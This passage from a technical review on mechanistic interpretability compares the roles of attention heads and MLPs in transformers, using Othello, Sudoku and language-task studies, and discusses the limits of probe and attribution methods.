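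Li and colleagues could read the colour of each square with nonlinear probes, but linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" reached only about 75% accuracy. This hindered attribution, because only a linear readout can be split into a sum of contributions from the components. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, solved this by changing the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the viewpoint of the player about to move. That viewpoint alternates, so a black disc that never flips is "mine" after one move and "yours" after the next. A linear probe for "black" would have to follow a direction that reverses at every move, which a probe for "mine" avoids. With the new labels, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, measured an accuracy of 90.8% after the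 first layer and 99.5% after the sixth.

The model also uses this board. When Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's colour by editing the stream along a probe direction, the model's average number of errors about the legal moves on the altered board fell from 2.72 to 0.10. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) deleted the probe directions from the stream after layer 5 and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes reached 33% accuracy, which is chance for three labels, so the original probes had not missed a second linear copy of the board.

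A high probe score is weaker evidence of computation than it seems. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted each square from who had placed a disc there and how long ago, without working out any flips. This method was right for about 80% of squares, compared with 98.6% for a linear probe on the model's residual stream. A component could therefore appear to contribute a lot by copying placements. Working out flips accounts for the remaining fifth of squares, and the probe closes 92% of the gap between the simpler method and perfect accuracy.

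### What the heads copy

Attention heads do almost all the computation needed to record which squares are empty. Each token names a square, so a head in layer 0 only has to copy that name to later positions. Nanda and colleagues multiplied each move's embedding by the value and output matrices of the layer 0 heads and compared the result with the probe's "empty" direction. The average cosine similarity was −0.86, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions, so the heads mark played squares as "not empty". A probe for empty versus occupied squares was 76.8% accurate on the embedding and 98.9% accurate after the layer 0 attention heads, before any MLP had run.

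Colours are harder to track because discs flip. Hazineh and colleagues found that many heads attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and many others only to moves by the opponent. In the game they examined, these two types made up nearly all the heads in layers 2 and 3 but only about a quarter in the last two layers. Both types also appeared in a single-layer model.

Heads that attend to only one player's moves are useful because the model's viewpoint alternates between players. The same player was about to move two moves ago, so "mine" in the residual stream at that position refers to the same player as it does now, while one move ago the labels were reversed. A head applies the same matrices to every position it copies from, so it can't keep the labels for some positions and reverse them for others. If it attends to only one player's moves, it can always keep them or always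 reverse them.

This scheme depends on the players strictly alternating, which fails when a player has no legal move and must pass, and the move list doesn't mark passes. Garg found that the model's top prediction was illegal in 1.3% of positions after a pass, compared with 0.06% of all positions. The heads' reliance on alternation may be part of the reason, but no experiment has traced these errors to the heads.

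A transformer also can't compute each board by updating the finished board from the previous move. A head in layer 3 reads only what layers 0 to 2 have written at earlier positions, before that board is finished. Nanda and colleagues point out that a move-by-move update would need as many layers as the game has moves, up to 60. The heads have to work with provisional boards, some of which contain mistakes.

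The "previous color circuit" is a proposal for how they do this. The heads' attention weights hardly change from game to game, with an average variance of 0.0007 over 200 games, and they usually shrink for more distant moves. An attention layer therefore computes something close to a fixed weighted average of the earlier streams. In the proposed circuit, this average copies each tile's colour from previous moves and gives the most weight to a position where the tile has just flipped, so the copied colour is roughly the one the tile took at its last flip.

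To test the proposal over 64,000 games, a researcher reduced the stream to its average plus a few directions that encode whether each tile is "mine", "yours" or newly flipped, then ran the attention layers on this reduced stream. For occupied tiles, the colours they wrote matched those from the real attention layers with an accuracy of 0.818, so the circuit is a rough approximation. Accuracy reached 0.97 for some combinations of layer, move and tile. The flip direction alone gave 0.768, so most of the copied colour can come from the record of recent flips. These figures measure agreement with the attention layers' actual output, which does not always match the true colour.

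### A single tile at position 19

One example shows how the copying combines with an MLP. At position 19 of one game, black is next to move, so "mine" means black. White's last move flipped the tile D3 from black to white, so the correct final label is "yours".

1. After layer 0, the stream at position 19 already has D3 as "yours". This is the right answer for the wrong reason, because the provisional board at position 18 also had D3 as white when it was still black.
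2. The attention heads of layer 1 change D3 to "mine". The likely source is position 16, where D3 had flipped to black and layer 0 had recorded the flip. This is the correct colour for the board before white's latest move.
3. The MLP of layer 1 writes that D3 has flipped and is now "yours". Attribution to single neurons traces this to L1N1411, neuron 1,411 in layer 1. Its input weights suggest that it responds when a disc lands on H7, G6 or F5 and flips a diagonal line that ends at C2, where a "yours" disc already stands.

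Attention here supplies the MLP with information and also corrects errors by taking a weighted average over about ten earlier moves. A mistake in one provisional board has limited effect on that average, especially when a flip recorded at another position contradicts it.

L1N1411 may depend on the colour that the layer 1 heads supplied, because a flip along the diagonal requires the tiles in between to be "mine". Direct-path attribution would not show this dependence. With "D3 is yours" as the readout, it would give the heads negative credit and the MLP positive credit, as if the MLP were only correcting an error in the heads' output.

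### Do single neurons carry out the flips?

One simple theory, based on L1N1411, is that each possible flip has its own neurons in the MLPs. The same researcher tested this on a large scale, using rules that each specified a "yours" tile at the end of a line, a direction, and the number of "mine" tiles to flip, from one to six. A neuron counted as following a rule if its average activation over 10,000 games was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied. For each move, the researcher left the neurons whose rules applied unchanged, replaced all the others in the layer with their average activations, and checked whether the layer still flipped the same tiles.

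Keeping only the matching neurons worked no better than replacing every neuron's activation with its average, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched that few were replaced. L1N1411 did pass the test on D3. The overall failure is only mild evidence against the theory that a few identifiable neurons perform each flip, because the test covered one family of rules and used a lenient threshold, and the researcher had checked the code thoroughly on only one example.

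The tested theory was a strict version of an earlier account, which describes Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics". In that account, the model updates the board by combining many independent rules, not by running a compact algorithm. Each rule covers a small region, and the rules' individual errors tend to cancel. Singh and colleagues quote one such rule, from neuron L1N421: if A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent's colour. The neuron fires even when B4 or C4 has the wrong colour for this rule, and the model then needs more layers to arrive at the correct board. The failed test doesn't rule out the earlier account, because with so many overlapping rules, the few neurons matched to one flip don't have to be sufficient by themselves.

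The evidence for rule-like neurons is much stronger in the layers that turn the board into legal moves. Othello has 1,036 line patterns that can make a move legal. For 75% of them, layers 4 to 6 contain a neuron that detects a group of patterns for the same move with an F1 score above 0.99, which means that it finds nearly all real cases and that nearly all its detections are correct.

Singh and colleagues searched for rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. A tree predicts the neuron's activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board, the latest move and the tiles it flipped. In layer 5, these trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The model's predictions stayed accurate when the researchers replaced well-explained neurons with their trees. Accuracy fell sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6, when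 they replaced the same neurons with their average activations.

They also tested specific rules. For each square, they zeroed the neurons that responded to one legal pattern, such as a diagonal, and measured how much the move's logit fell. Outside the central 4×4 area, it fell by 1.85 when that pattern was present and by 0.68 when only a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons are therefore fairly specific, but the move lost more than nine-tenths of its probability in only 34% of the positions with the chosen pattern, so much of the mechanism lies outside these neurons.

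The failed flip test was about how MLPs build the board, while the best decision trees mostly describe neurons that read a board already in the residual stream. Singh and colleagues likewise conclude that layers 0 to 4 build a more distributed representation. Their account excludes mechanisms that carry flips across moves, because those are not rule-based. More than half the neurons in layer 5 also lack an accurate tree.

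Neurons are not this clear in every game-playing model. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied Leela Chess Zero, which reads the board as one token per square. They trained sparse replacements to imitate its attention and MLP layers. Three chess players then rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently each unit responded to the same kind of situation. Ordinary MLP neurons averaged 2.05, units in the MLP replacements 4.15, and units in the attention replacements 3.73. Attention again moved information between squares, in one case carrying information about which squares a bishop controlled to the place where the model assessed a checkmate.

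### From the board to a legal move

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, located the layer by which an Othello model's representation of the board is complete. They trained a new model with the same architecture, then prevented its later layers from attending to any position except the current one. Restricting the last two layers raised the prediction loss by only 0.013 nats, while restricting the last three raised it by 0.076 and restricting the last four or more raised it by over 0.258. Even the 0.013 increase is not negligible, since the intact model's loss was only 0.018 nats above that of the best possible predictor. Still, by the end of the fifth layer the model has gathered nearly all the information it needs from earlier moves.

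Editing the board gave a matching result. Brodjian and colleagues used a small network to generate a complete residual stream from an altered board, then wrote it into the model at different depths. The edit changed the predicted moves correctly only after the fourth and fifth layers. Hazineh and colleagues had found that edits to the last two layers of their model had no effect, although linear probes could decode the board there almost perfectly. Attribution with a late probe could therefore credit heads and MLPs for maintaining a board representation that no longer affects the prediction.

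Another experiment on Othello-GPT found that the last MLP needs remarkably little of the stream at its own position. Write $r_0$ for the stream after layer 0, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ for the attention and MLP outputs of layer *l*. The last MLP normally receives the left-hand sum, and the experiment replaced it with the right-hand one:

$$r_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{6}(a_l + m_l) + a_7 \quad\longrightarrow\quad r_0 + a_7 .$$

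After the change, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.061% of the time on 1,024 games, compared with 0.007% for the intact model. The error rate was almost nine times as high but still very low. The F1 score for the whole set of legal moves fell from 0.993 to 0.961, so measuring only the top prediction understates the damage.

This result shows that the heads of layer 7 can pass on nearly all of what layers 1 to 6 computed in a form the final MLP can use. Those earlier layers may still be necessary, because the heads read everything they wrote. If the original model resembles the one that Brodjian and colleagues trained, the last heads need to collect little from earlier moves and may mostly copy information from the current position back to itself. Earlier MLPs would then have produced much of what direct-path attribution credits to attention in layer 7.

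The final MLP also reduces the scores of some legal moves. Removing pattern-detecting neurons from layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average, but removing those in layer 7 raised it by 15%. Moves in the training games were picked uniformly at random from the legal ones, so the model should give each legal move equal probability. The layer 7 neurons may hold back moves that earlier layers have promoted too strongly. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, saw the last MLP lower one move's logit, and lower it less when he altered an earlier component. He suspected that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training, had encouraged this kind of redundancy.

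The sequence from moves to board to legal moves is also an incomplete account of how the model works. From around move 30, Nanda and colleagues found positions where the model had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board, and these became more common towards the end of the game. With few empty squares left, simpler cues may be enough. Editing the model's board representation still worked in this phase, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit, so the model seems to use both the board and simpler cues. Its predictions do get worse late in the game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured a total probability of 7.1% on illegal moves by move 58.

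### Eliminating candidates in Sudoku

In Sudoku, digits never flip, and the difficulty lies in combining constraints. Each row, column and 3×3 box must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions. It completely solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

As with Othello, the result depended on what the probes were trained to predict. Linear probes for the digit in each cell reached only about 80% accuracy, while probes for whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box were perfectly accurate in the middle layers. Altering the residual stream to indicate that a digit was already present in all three groups containing a cell lowered the logit for placing it in that cell by up to 25.

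Many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one row, column or box, or to a band of three. Their direct contributions lower the logits of digits already there and raise those of missing digits. Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the outputs of three such heads with their averages and measured how much the logits of illegal placements rose. As a control, they repeated the measurement for each head in a region of the same kind that it did not specialise in.

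| Head | Region | Change in its own region | Change in the control region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

The heads therefore suppress illegal digits in their own regions and have little effect elsewhere. Unlike the heads in Othello-GPT, which mainly carry colour information forward, these heads directly make some answers more likely than others.

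The last MLP contains 91 neurons that each detect when a particular cell has only one possible digit left, with one or two neurons for every cell. Each neuron makes the model fill its cell next. It doesn't choose the digit, since its output vector raises all nine digits for the cell by nearly the same amount, about 3 logits. The correct digit already ranked first among the nine in 98.77% of cases before this MLP ran.

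Averaging out the neurons for one cell lowered the correct placement's logit by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, but barely affected another cell with a single remaining digit. The figure of 3 is smaller than 11.4 probably because it comes from the neuron's output vector alone, before multiplication by its activation.

Kniazev and Fijalkow call this a fully mechanistic account of how the model fills such cells, but it omits the MLPs of the first seven layers. They asked which components write the record of rows, columns and boxes, but analysed only attention heads. Those heads read streams that earlier MLPs had already changed, and the 98.77% figure includes everything that heads and MLPs wrote before the last MLP. The ablations show that heads enforce constraints, but not how much of the record comes from MLPs.

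## Attention and MLPs in language tasks

Most language tasks have no equivalent of the game board to check a model against, so researchers have to decide what to measure. Their decisions have led to very different accounts, some consisting entirely of attention heads and others giving MLPs the main role.

### Recognising a task from examples

Hendel and colleagues' task vector is a copy of the whole residual stream, so it mixes the outputs of heads and MLPs. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) built a similar vector from a few attention heads alone. One example prompt is "vanish → appear, short → tall, increase →", which a capable model continues with "decrease". The researchers averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, so that "tall" might follow "vanish" and the model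 could no longer work out the rule. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

The heads with the largest average effect across tasks form a set $\mathcal{A}$. If $\bar{a}^t$ is a head's average output on task *t*, the function vector for that task is

$$v^t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^t .$$

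Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested how much models depend on these heads. They added $v^t$ to shuffled prompts a third of the way through each of 12 models, which had 70 million to 7 billion parameters. This recovered most of the accuracy that intact demonstrations give in most of the models, with Pythia-2.8B the exception.

Yin and Steinhardt also found that disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models. Induction heads continue repeated text, and many researchers had thought they were the main mechanism behind learning from demonstrations. To compare the two types, Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of the top-scoring heads of each type with averages and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten demonstrations per prompt.

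Induction heads and function-vector heads are hard to separate because function-vector heads also tend to have high induction scores, typically around the 90th to 95th percentile. The researchers therefore repeated the test, disabling heads of each type but sparing the top 2% of heads of the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling the remaining function-vector heads still reduced accuracy sharply.

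Earlier work measured learning from context by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, the ranking reversed in the larger models, where induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as model size increased.

Later methods combine or classify the heads differently but still leave out MLPs. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, gave every head its own weight and computed a separate vector for each layer:

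$$v_l^t = \sum_h \omega_{l,h}\, \bar{a}_{l,h}^t .$$

Gradient descent sets the weights $\omega_{l,h}$ so that the model, with its own parameters frozen, answers shuffled prompts correctly. The method worked on language tasks and also on numerical functions, where ordinary function vectors failed. However, training finds the combination of head outputs that best steers the model, which may differ from the one the model normally uses.

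Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, separated heads that recognise the set of possible answers from heads that choose among them. Suppose the possible answers are "positive" and "negative". A head that adds 3 to both logits makes the model more likely to give one of the two labels but favours neither. A head that adds 1 to the correct label's logit and subtracts 1 from the other's favours the correct label.

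A head's recognition score is the length of the part of its output that lies in the space spanned by the label vectors. Its choice score is the gap it creates between correct and incorrect labels, divided by its recognition score. The head that raises both labels scores 4.2 for recognition and 0 for choice, while the head that separates them scores 1.4 for both. By these scores, induction heads mostly do recognition. The top 10% of induction heads ranked around the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for choice.

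Yang and colleagues write the residual stream as a full sum that includes an MLP term for every layer, but they score only the heads. The same projections and the replacement test that Todd and colleagues used would also work on MLP outputs.

MLPs could perform much of the computation in these tasks even when the replacement test attributes it to heads. MLPs at the demonstration positions run before later heads copy information from there, so they may already have computed that "short" and "tall" are opposites. The test would then attribute this result to the head that copies it. The test also measures a head's total effect, which includes what later MLPs do with its output. When researchers add a function vector a third of the way through a 32-layer model, about 20 MLPs still run after it, and some of them may turn "give the opposite" into "decrease". Function vectors therefore show that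 head outputs alone can specify the task for later layers, but they are much weaker evidence that heads infer the rule or apply it.

### Recalling facts and comparing numbers

Research on factual recall came to centre on MLPs. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so that the model no longer produced the answer, and then restored the original values at one place at a time. Restoring MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, was especially effective at recovering the answer. The researchers concluded that these MLPs store facts, and edited the weights of a single MLP to change how the model completed prompts about a subject.

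Attention heads also play an important part in recall. Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2023 that early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the residual stream at the subject's position, and that attention heads later extract the attribute the prompt asks for. In this account, direct-path attribution at the last position would attribute "Seattle" to the heads, because the MLPs that retrieved the fact wrote their outputs at the subject's position, and those outputs can reach the last position only through attention. Restoring outputs at the subject's position and projecting outputs at the last position can therefore give opposite impressions of the same process.

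Evidence from editing also challenges the claim about storage. If restoring values showed where the model stores a fact, that layer should be the best place to edit it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, cite evidence from 2023 that researchers cannot straightforwardly infer where to edit from which layer is important, and that edits can change unrelated answers. Their own experiments suggest one reason, which is that largely the same MLPs were important in unrelated tasks, so editing one could affect several behaviours.

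MLPs are more active in the "greater-than" task, the earlier example where GPT-2 Small completes the year a war ended. In the 2023 account, attention heads carry the start year to the last position, and MLPs in the final layers raise the probabilities of later years. Because these MLPs write at the last position, direct-path attribution counts their contribution, but not that of the MLPs that retrieve facts at the subject.

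That account covers one small model from 2019 and one narrow task, but newer models also seem to rely on MLPs for arithmetic. Li and Subramani studied two-digit addition in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 problems, they estimated the effect of every head and every whole MLP. The circuit for addition consisted of the components that ranked in the top 1% on at least half the problems. MLPs made up 67% to 100% of this circuit in all five models, with either of two estimation methods. Each circuit has at most about a dozen components, so adding or removing one can change the percentage considerably.

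### Subject-verb agreement in 18 neurons and one head

Subject-verb agreement is a rare case where researchers have identified the individual neurons on both sides of an attention head. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, each with eight heads and 8,192 neurons. Given the start of a sentence, such as "The guard near the doctors", the model should assign a higher probability to "is" than to "are" because the subject is singular. The agreement gap *G* measures this difference as the log-probability of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. Across 192 test pairs, the intact model's average gap was 3.48.

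The researchers tested their circuit in two ways. For necessity, they replaced its activations with averages and measured how much of the gap disappeared:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{average}}}{G} = \frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} = 78\% .$$

For sufficiency, they took the circuit's activations from the matching sentence with a plural subject, "The guards near the doctors", and inserted them into the run on the singular sentence. They did the same in the other direction for plural subjects. Changing the subject itself reverses the gap to −3.48, so the score compares the circuit's effect with that complete reversal:

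$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{inserted}}}{G - G_{\text{reversed}}} = \frac{3.48 + 2.29}{3.48 + 3.48} = 83\% .$$

This is an easier test than faithfulness, because the rest of the model keeps running normally instead of being ablated.

The computation has three stages. Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 detect plural nouns at the subject. One of them, in layer 5, has an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns and −0.10 on singular ones. A single attention head in layer 13 carries the noun's grammatical number to the last position. The head's value vector there has 256 dimensions, but one direction accounts for essentially all of the head's effect on agreement.

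At the last position, eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 respond to the information about the subject's grammatical number that arrives there. Three of them push towards the correct verb form. One has an average activation of 2.88 after plural subjects and promotes "are", "were" and "have", while another responds to singular subjects and promotes the singular forms. The other five push towards the wrong form, and replacing all five activations with averages widened the agreement gap by 24.7%.

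The attention head alone has a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%. The full circuit scores 11 or 15 points higher, depending on the measure, but this gap understates the neurons' contribution. The ten neurons at the subject act largely through the head, so the head's score already includes most of their effect. In a separate test, a set of about 31 neurons at the subject reached 50% on both measures without the head. The head's 67% and the neurons' 50% add up to more than 100% because the head and the neurons lie on the same path.

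The circuit omits some of what the model uses for agreement. A head in layer 15 carries a weaker signal, and neurons at the preposition also contribute. Yao and colleagues left out the first MLP, in layer 0, because replacing its output at the subject with an average was so destructive. This raised the prediction loss on the correct verb by 0.82 nats, while replacing the layer 5 MLP's output in the same way had almost no effect. They suspect that the first MLP creates the representation of grammatical number that the circuit then transports. But the loss would also rise if the MLP only made the subject noun recognisable, so this result doesn't settle where the representation comes from.

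The circuit also works well on sentences that weren't used to find it. On 80 sentence beginnings from Wikipedia, its necessity was 73% and its sufficiency 82%. Sufficiency fell to 42% when the researchers put an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The neurons that determine the verb form may do so only when the predicted word directly follows a noun.

The contributions of attention heads and MLPs also changed during training, although the model's behaviour barely did. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1B already chose correctly in 99.0% of sentence pairs, compared with 94.8% at the end. At step 2,000 it relied mainly on two heads in layer 15, and reaching 50% on both measures took about 555 neurons at the subject. By step 18,000, the head in layer 13 had become the most important. Ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model ended with different leading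 heads, so where one trained model performs a task is a poor guide to where another will.

### Choosing between sooner and later

Preferences are harder to localise because a choice can depend on many parts of the prompt. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B to choose between options with rewards at different times. They scored individual heads and neurons with EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients to estimate the effects of patching.

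A few heads in layers 21 to 26 had especially high scores, while the MLP scores were spread over many neurons in layers 31 to 35. Attention received most of the total. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that heads first gather information about time from the prompt and MLPs then turn it into an answer. However, no component accounted for more than about 1% of the total, and the scores had no natural cutoff between important and unimportant components. They therefore trust the scores as a guide to which layers matter, but not to which individual heads or neurons do.

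They also patched whole attention layers and whole MLPs on 71 pairs of prompts with explicit time horizons. Attention in layer 24 had the largest effect on the model's choice, with a disruption score of about 0.56. The next largest scores were about 0.31 for attention in layer 21, and about 0.27 and 0.24 for the MLPs in layers 35 and 31. These two MLPs had effects similar in size to that of attention in layer 21, so the impression that MLPs matter less comes partly from comparing single neurons with heads.

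Gradient estimates on the same prompts give a different ranking. The researchers estimated how much a component from the altered prompt disrupts the original choice and how much a component from the original prompt restores it. For disruption, the estimates for attention were near zero in every layer, and the MLP in layer 31 stood out. In the patching experiment, attention in layer 24 was the most disruptive component. Both methods identify the same layers, as Rios-Sialer and colleagues emphasise, but they differ on whether attention or MLPs matter more there.

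The choice of readout would also affect the MLPs' share. A linear probe distinguished short-term from long-term choices with 99.2% accuracy after layer 26, before the MLPs in layers 31 to 35 run. If that probe were the readout, direct-path attribution would give those MLPs no credit.

The final answer is an imperfect measure of a preference about time. In 960 investment prompts, the model chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive by then, but the model picked the larger one 47–53% of the time. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options, so components that influence such a choice may partly process that order instead of the options' timing.

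In a related task, where the model had to classify a time horizon as short or long, layer 24 was again the most important attention layer, but the strongest MLPs were now mostly in layers 8 to 11. Attention is shared across this pair of tasks and the MLPs are more task-specific, the reverse of what Li and Subramani found across a wider range of tasks.

### MLPs that many tasks share

Li and Subramani compared circuits for six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice question about colours, and easy and hard science questions. They ranked components with EAP-IG and RelP, a modified gradient method from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of each circuit made up of attention heads; the rest is whole MLPs.

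| Task and model | Top 1%, EAP-IG | Top 1%, RelP | Top 10%, EAP-IG | Top 10%, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| Indirect objects, Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 100% | 5% | 81% |
| Addition, Llama 3.2 3B | 33% | 0% | 51% | 47% |
| Indirect objects, Llama 3.2 3B | 40% | 100% | 65% | 60% |

In every column, attention's share is at least as high for indirect objects as for addition. The same is true in the other three models wherever both circuits contain any components. That difference between tasks seems fairly robust, but its size varies with the method. For indirect objects in Gemma 2 2B, the circuit made of the top 10% of components is 5% attention by one method and 81% by the other. Across all models and tasks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped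 by 0.56.

Attention's share also rises with the size of the circuit, simply because heads far outnumber MLPs. Llama 3.2 3B has 672 attention heads and 28 MLPs. In a typical addition problem, the top 1% of components contains about one head and six MLPs. The top 10% contains 42 heads and all 28 MLPs, so any components added after that must be heads. The top 30% contains 182 heads, which brings attention's share to 87%, up from 16% in the top 1%.

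When EAP-IG selects the top 10%, seventeen components belong to the circuits of all six tasks in this model. Fourteen are MLPs, half of those in the model, and three are heads. One head attends mostly to the beginning-of-text token. The other two attend to whatever is relevant in the prompt, such as digits in addition or names in indirect object identification. When Li and Subramani compared the tasks in pairs, MLPs also made up most of the shared components in the other models, while heads appeared mainly among the components found in only one of the two circuits.

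A component that appears in only one task's circuit can still matter for other tasks. The researchers zeroed the components that two tasks' circuits shared and, separately, those that belonged to only one. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components that belonged to only one task's circuit usually hurt other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was again the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy compared with 25% for the other tasks. The ranking method may therefore have selected some heads in these single-task sets by mistake, or the heads may help with a task but be unable to perform it without the shared MLPs.

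The results changed when the researchers looked inside the MLPs. They built circuits from individual neurons, with no attention heads, and compared them with the circuits made of heads and whole MLPs. The "specificity gap" in the next table is the accuracy lost by zeroing a task's own circuit, minus the average accuracy lost by zeroing another task's circuit.

| Measure | Heads and whole MLPs, EAP-IG | Heads and whole MLPs, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
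|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a typical example's circuit that recurs across the task | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Different tasks thus use many of the same MLPs but largely different neurons within them. Zeroing the neurons that one task relies on damages that task much more than the others, so some task-specific computation happens in the MLPs. Someone who looked only at which whole MLPs each task uses would miss this, and would conclude that MLPs do general-purpose work and that everything specific to the task happens in the heads.

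Neurons have the opposite drawback as units of explanation. Few recur across examples of a task, so a short list of neurons may describe a particular prompt better than the task in general. Results also vary by task. For example, zeroing the neuron circuit for indirect objects didn't change the model's accuracy on that task. Using averages instead of zeros didn't change the main findings.

### Which comparisons are like for like

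The table below lists the tasks. Its entries come from different models and different kinds of measurement, so they don't show for which task attention matters most.

| Task | Method | Attention's part | MLPs' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a task from examples | Inserting or removing average head outputs | About 2% of heads can convey the task | Not measured |
| Recalling a fact | Restoring values after adding noise, with later work on attention | Extracts the requested attribute | Middle-layer MLPs retrieve information at the subject |
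| Comparing years | Tracing a circuit in GPT-2 Small | Carries the start year | Final MLPs promote later years |
| Subject-verb agreement | Averaging or swapping activations | One head: 67% necessity, 68% sufficiency | With 18 neurons added: 78% and 83% |
| Choosing between sooner and later | Patching whole layers | Scores of 0.56 and 0.31 | Scores of 0.27 and 0.24 |
| Components shared by six tasks | EAP-IG in Llama 3.2 3B | 3 of 672 heads | 14 of 28 MLPs |

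The row on recognising a task can't be used to compare heads with MLPs, because the researchers didn't score MLPs. The agreement scores also can't be used to divide the contribution into percentages, since the head and the neurons lie on the same path. The last row compares a whole MLP, with its thousands of neurons, to single heads, which makes the MLP more likely to pass the threshold on every task.

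The baselines also remove different information. Shuffling the answers in a prompt preserves the set of possible answers, so a component that only recognises that set may show little effect. Swapping the subject's number changes nothing else about the noun, which hides components that identify the noun. Adding noise to the subject removes both the noun's identity and its number, so it tends to make early processing of the subject look more important than a swap would.

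The fairest comparisons of attention and MLPs stay within one study and use the same kind of unit for both. When whole layers were patched in Qwen3-4B, for example, the strongest attention layer had about twice the effect of the strongest MLP. Comparing addition with indirect objects in the same model, with the same method and circuit size, also isolates the effect of the task. MLPs consistently have a larger share in addition at the smaller circuit sizes, but neither estimation method reliably measures how much larger.

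## Why many circuit analyses leave MLPs out

Several of the studies above scored attention heads but not MLPs. Some of the reasons concern how hard MLPs are to study, and others concern what a circuit is supposed to explain.

### What makes MLPs harder to study

Elhage and colleagues, whose 2021 framework shaped much of the later research on circuits, worked mainly on models with at most two layers and no MLPs. They focused on attention heads because these posed problems that earlier research on vision models had not faced. Leaving out MLPs, on which they had made much less progress, also simplified the mathematics. Only one-third of the parameters are outside the MLPs, and the researchers warned that heads-only methods could explain even less than that because many heads interact with MLPs.

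The most practical advantage of a head for circuit analysis is its attention pattern. In a 20-token prompt, the pattern at the last position consists of 20 numbers, one for each token. The nearest equivalent for an MLP is a list of thousands of neuron activations that aren't matched to individual tokens in the prompt.

However, attention patterns show less about a head than they seem to. When nothing in the text matches, a head often attends to a default token and copies almost nothing from it. Elhage and colleagues therefore scale each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position. The pattern also doesn't show why a head attends where it does. For an induction head, that depends on an earlier head's output. Attention patterns make it easier to form hypotheses about heads, which is a good reason to study heads first, but it isn't evidence that heads matter more than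 MLPs.

A head is also linear once its attention pattern is fixed. In a model without MLPs, researchers can multiply the weight matrices along a path from the embedding to the logits and obtain a table of how each input token affects each output token. An MLP interrupts this product. In a one-layer model, ignoring biases and normalisation, the input to neuron *n* at position *i* is still a simple sum,

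$$k_n \cdot \Big(x_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W^h_O W^h_V\, x_j\Big),$$

but the activation function then acts on the whole sum, so the effect of one term depends on the others.

A finding about an MLP on one prompt may not hold on another. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates another feature after the MLP. Patching can show this for one input, but not whether English surnames would have the same effect or whether Polish surnames always do. Dunefsky et al. try to get around this problem with transcoders, which are sparse approximations of MLPs.

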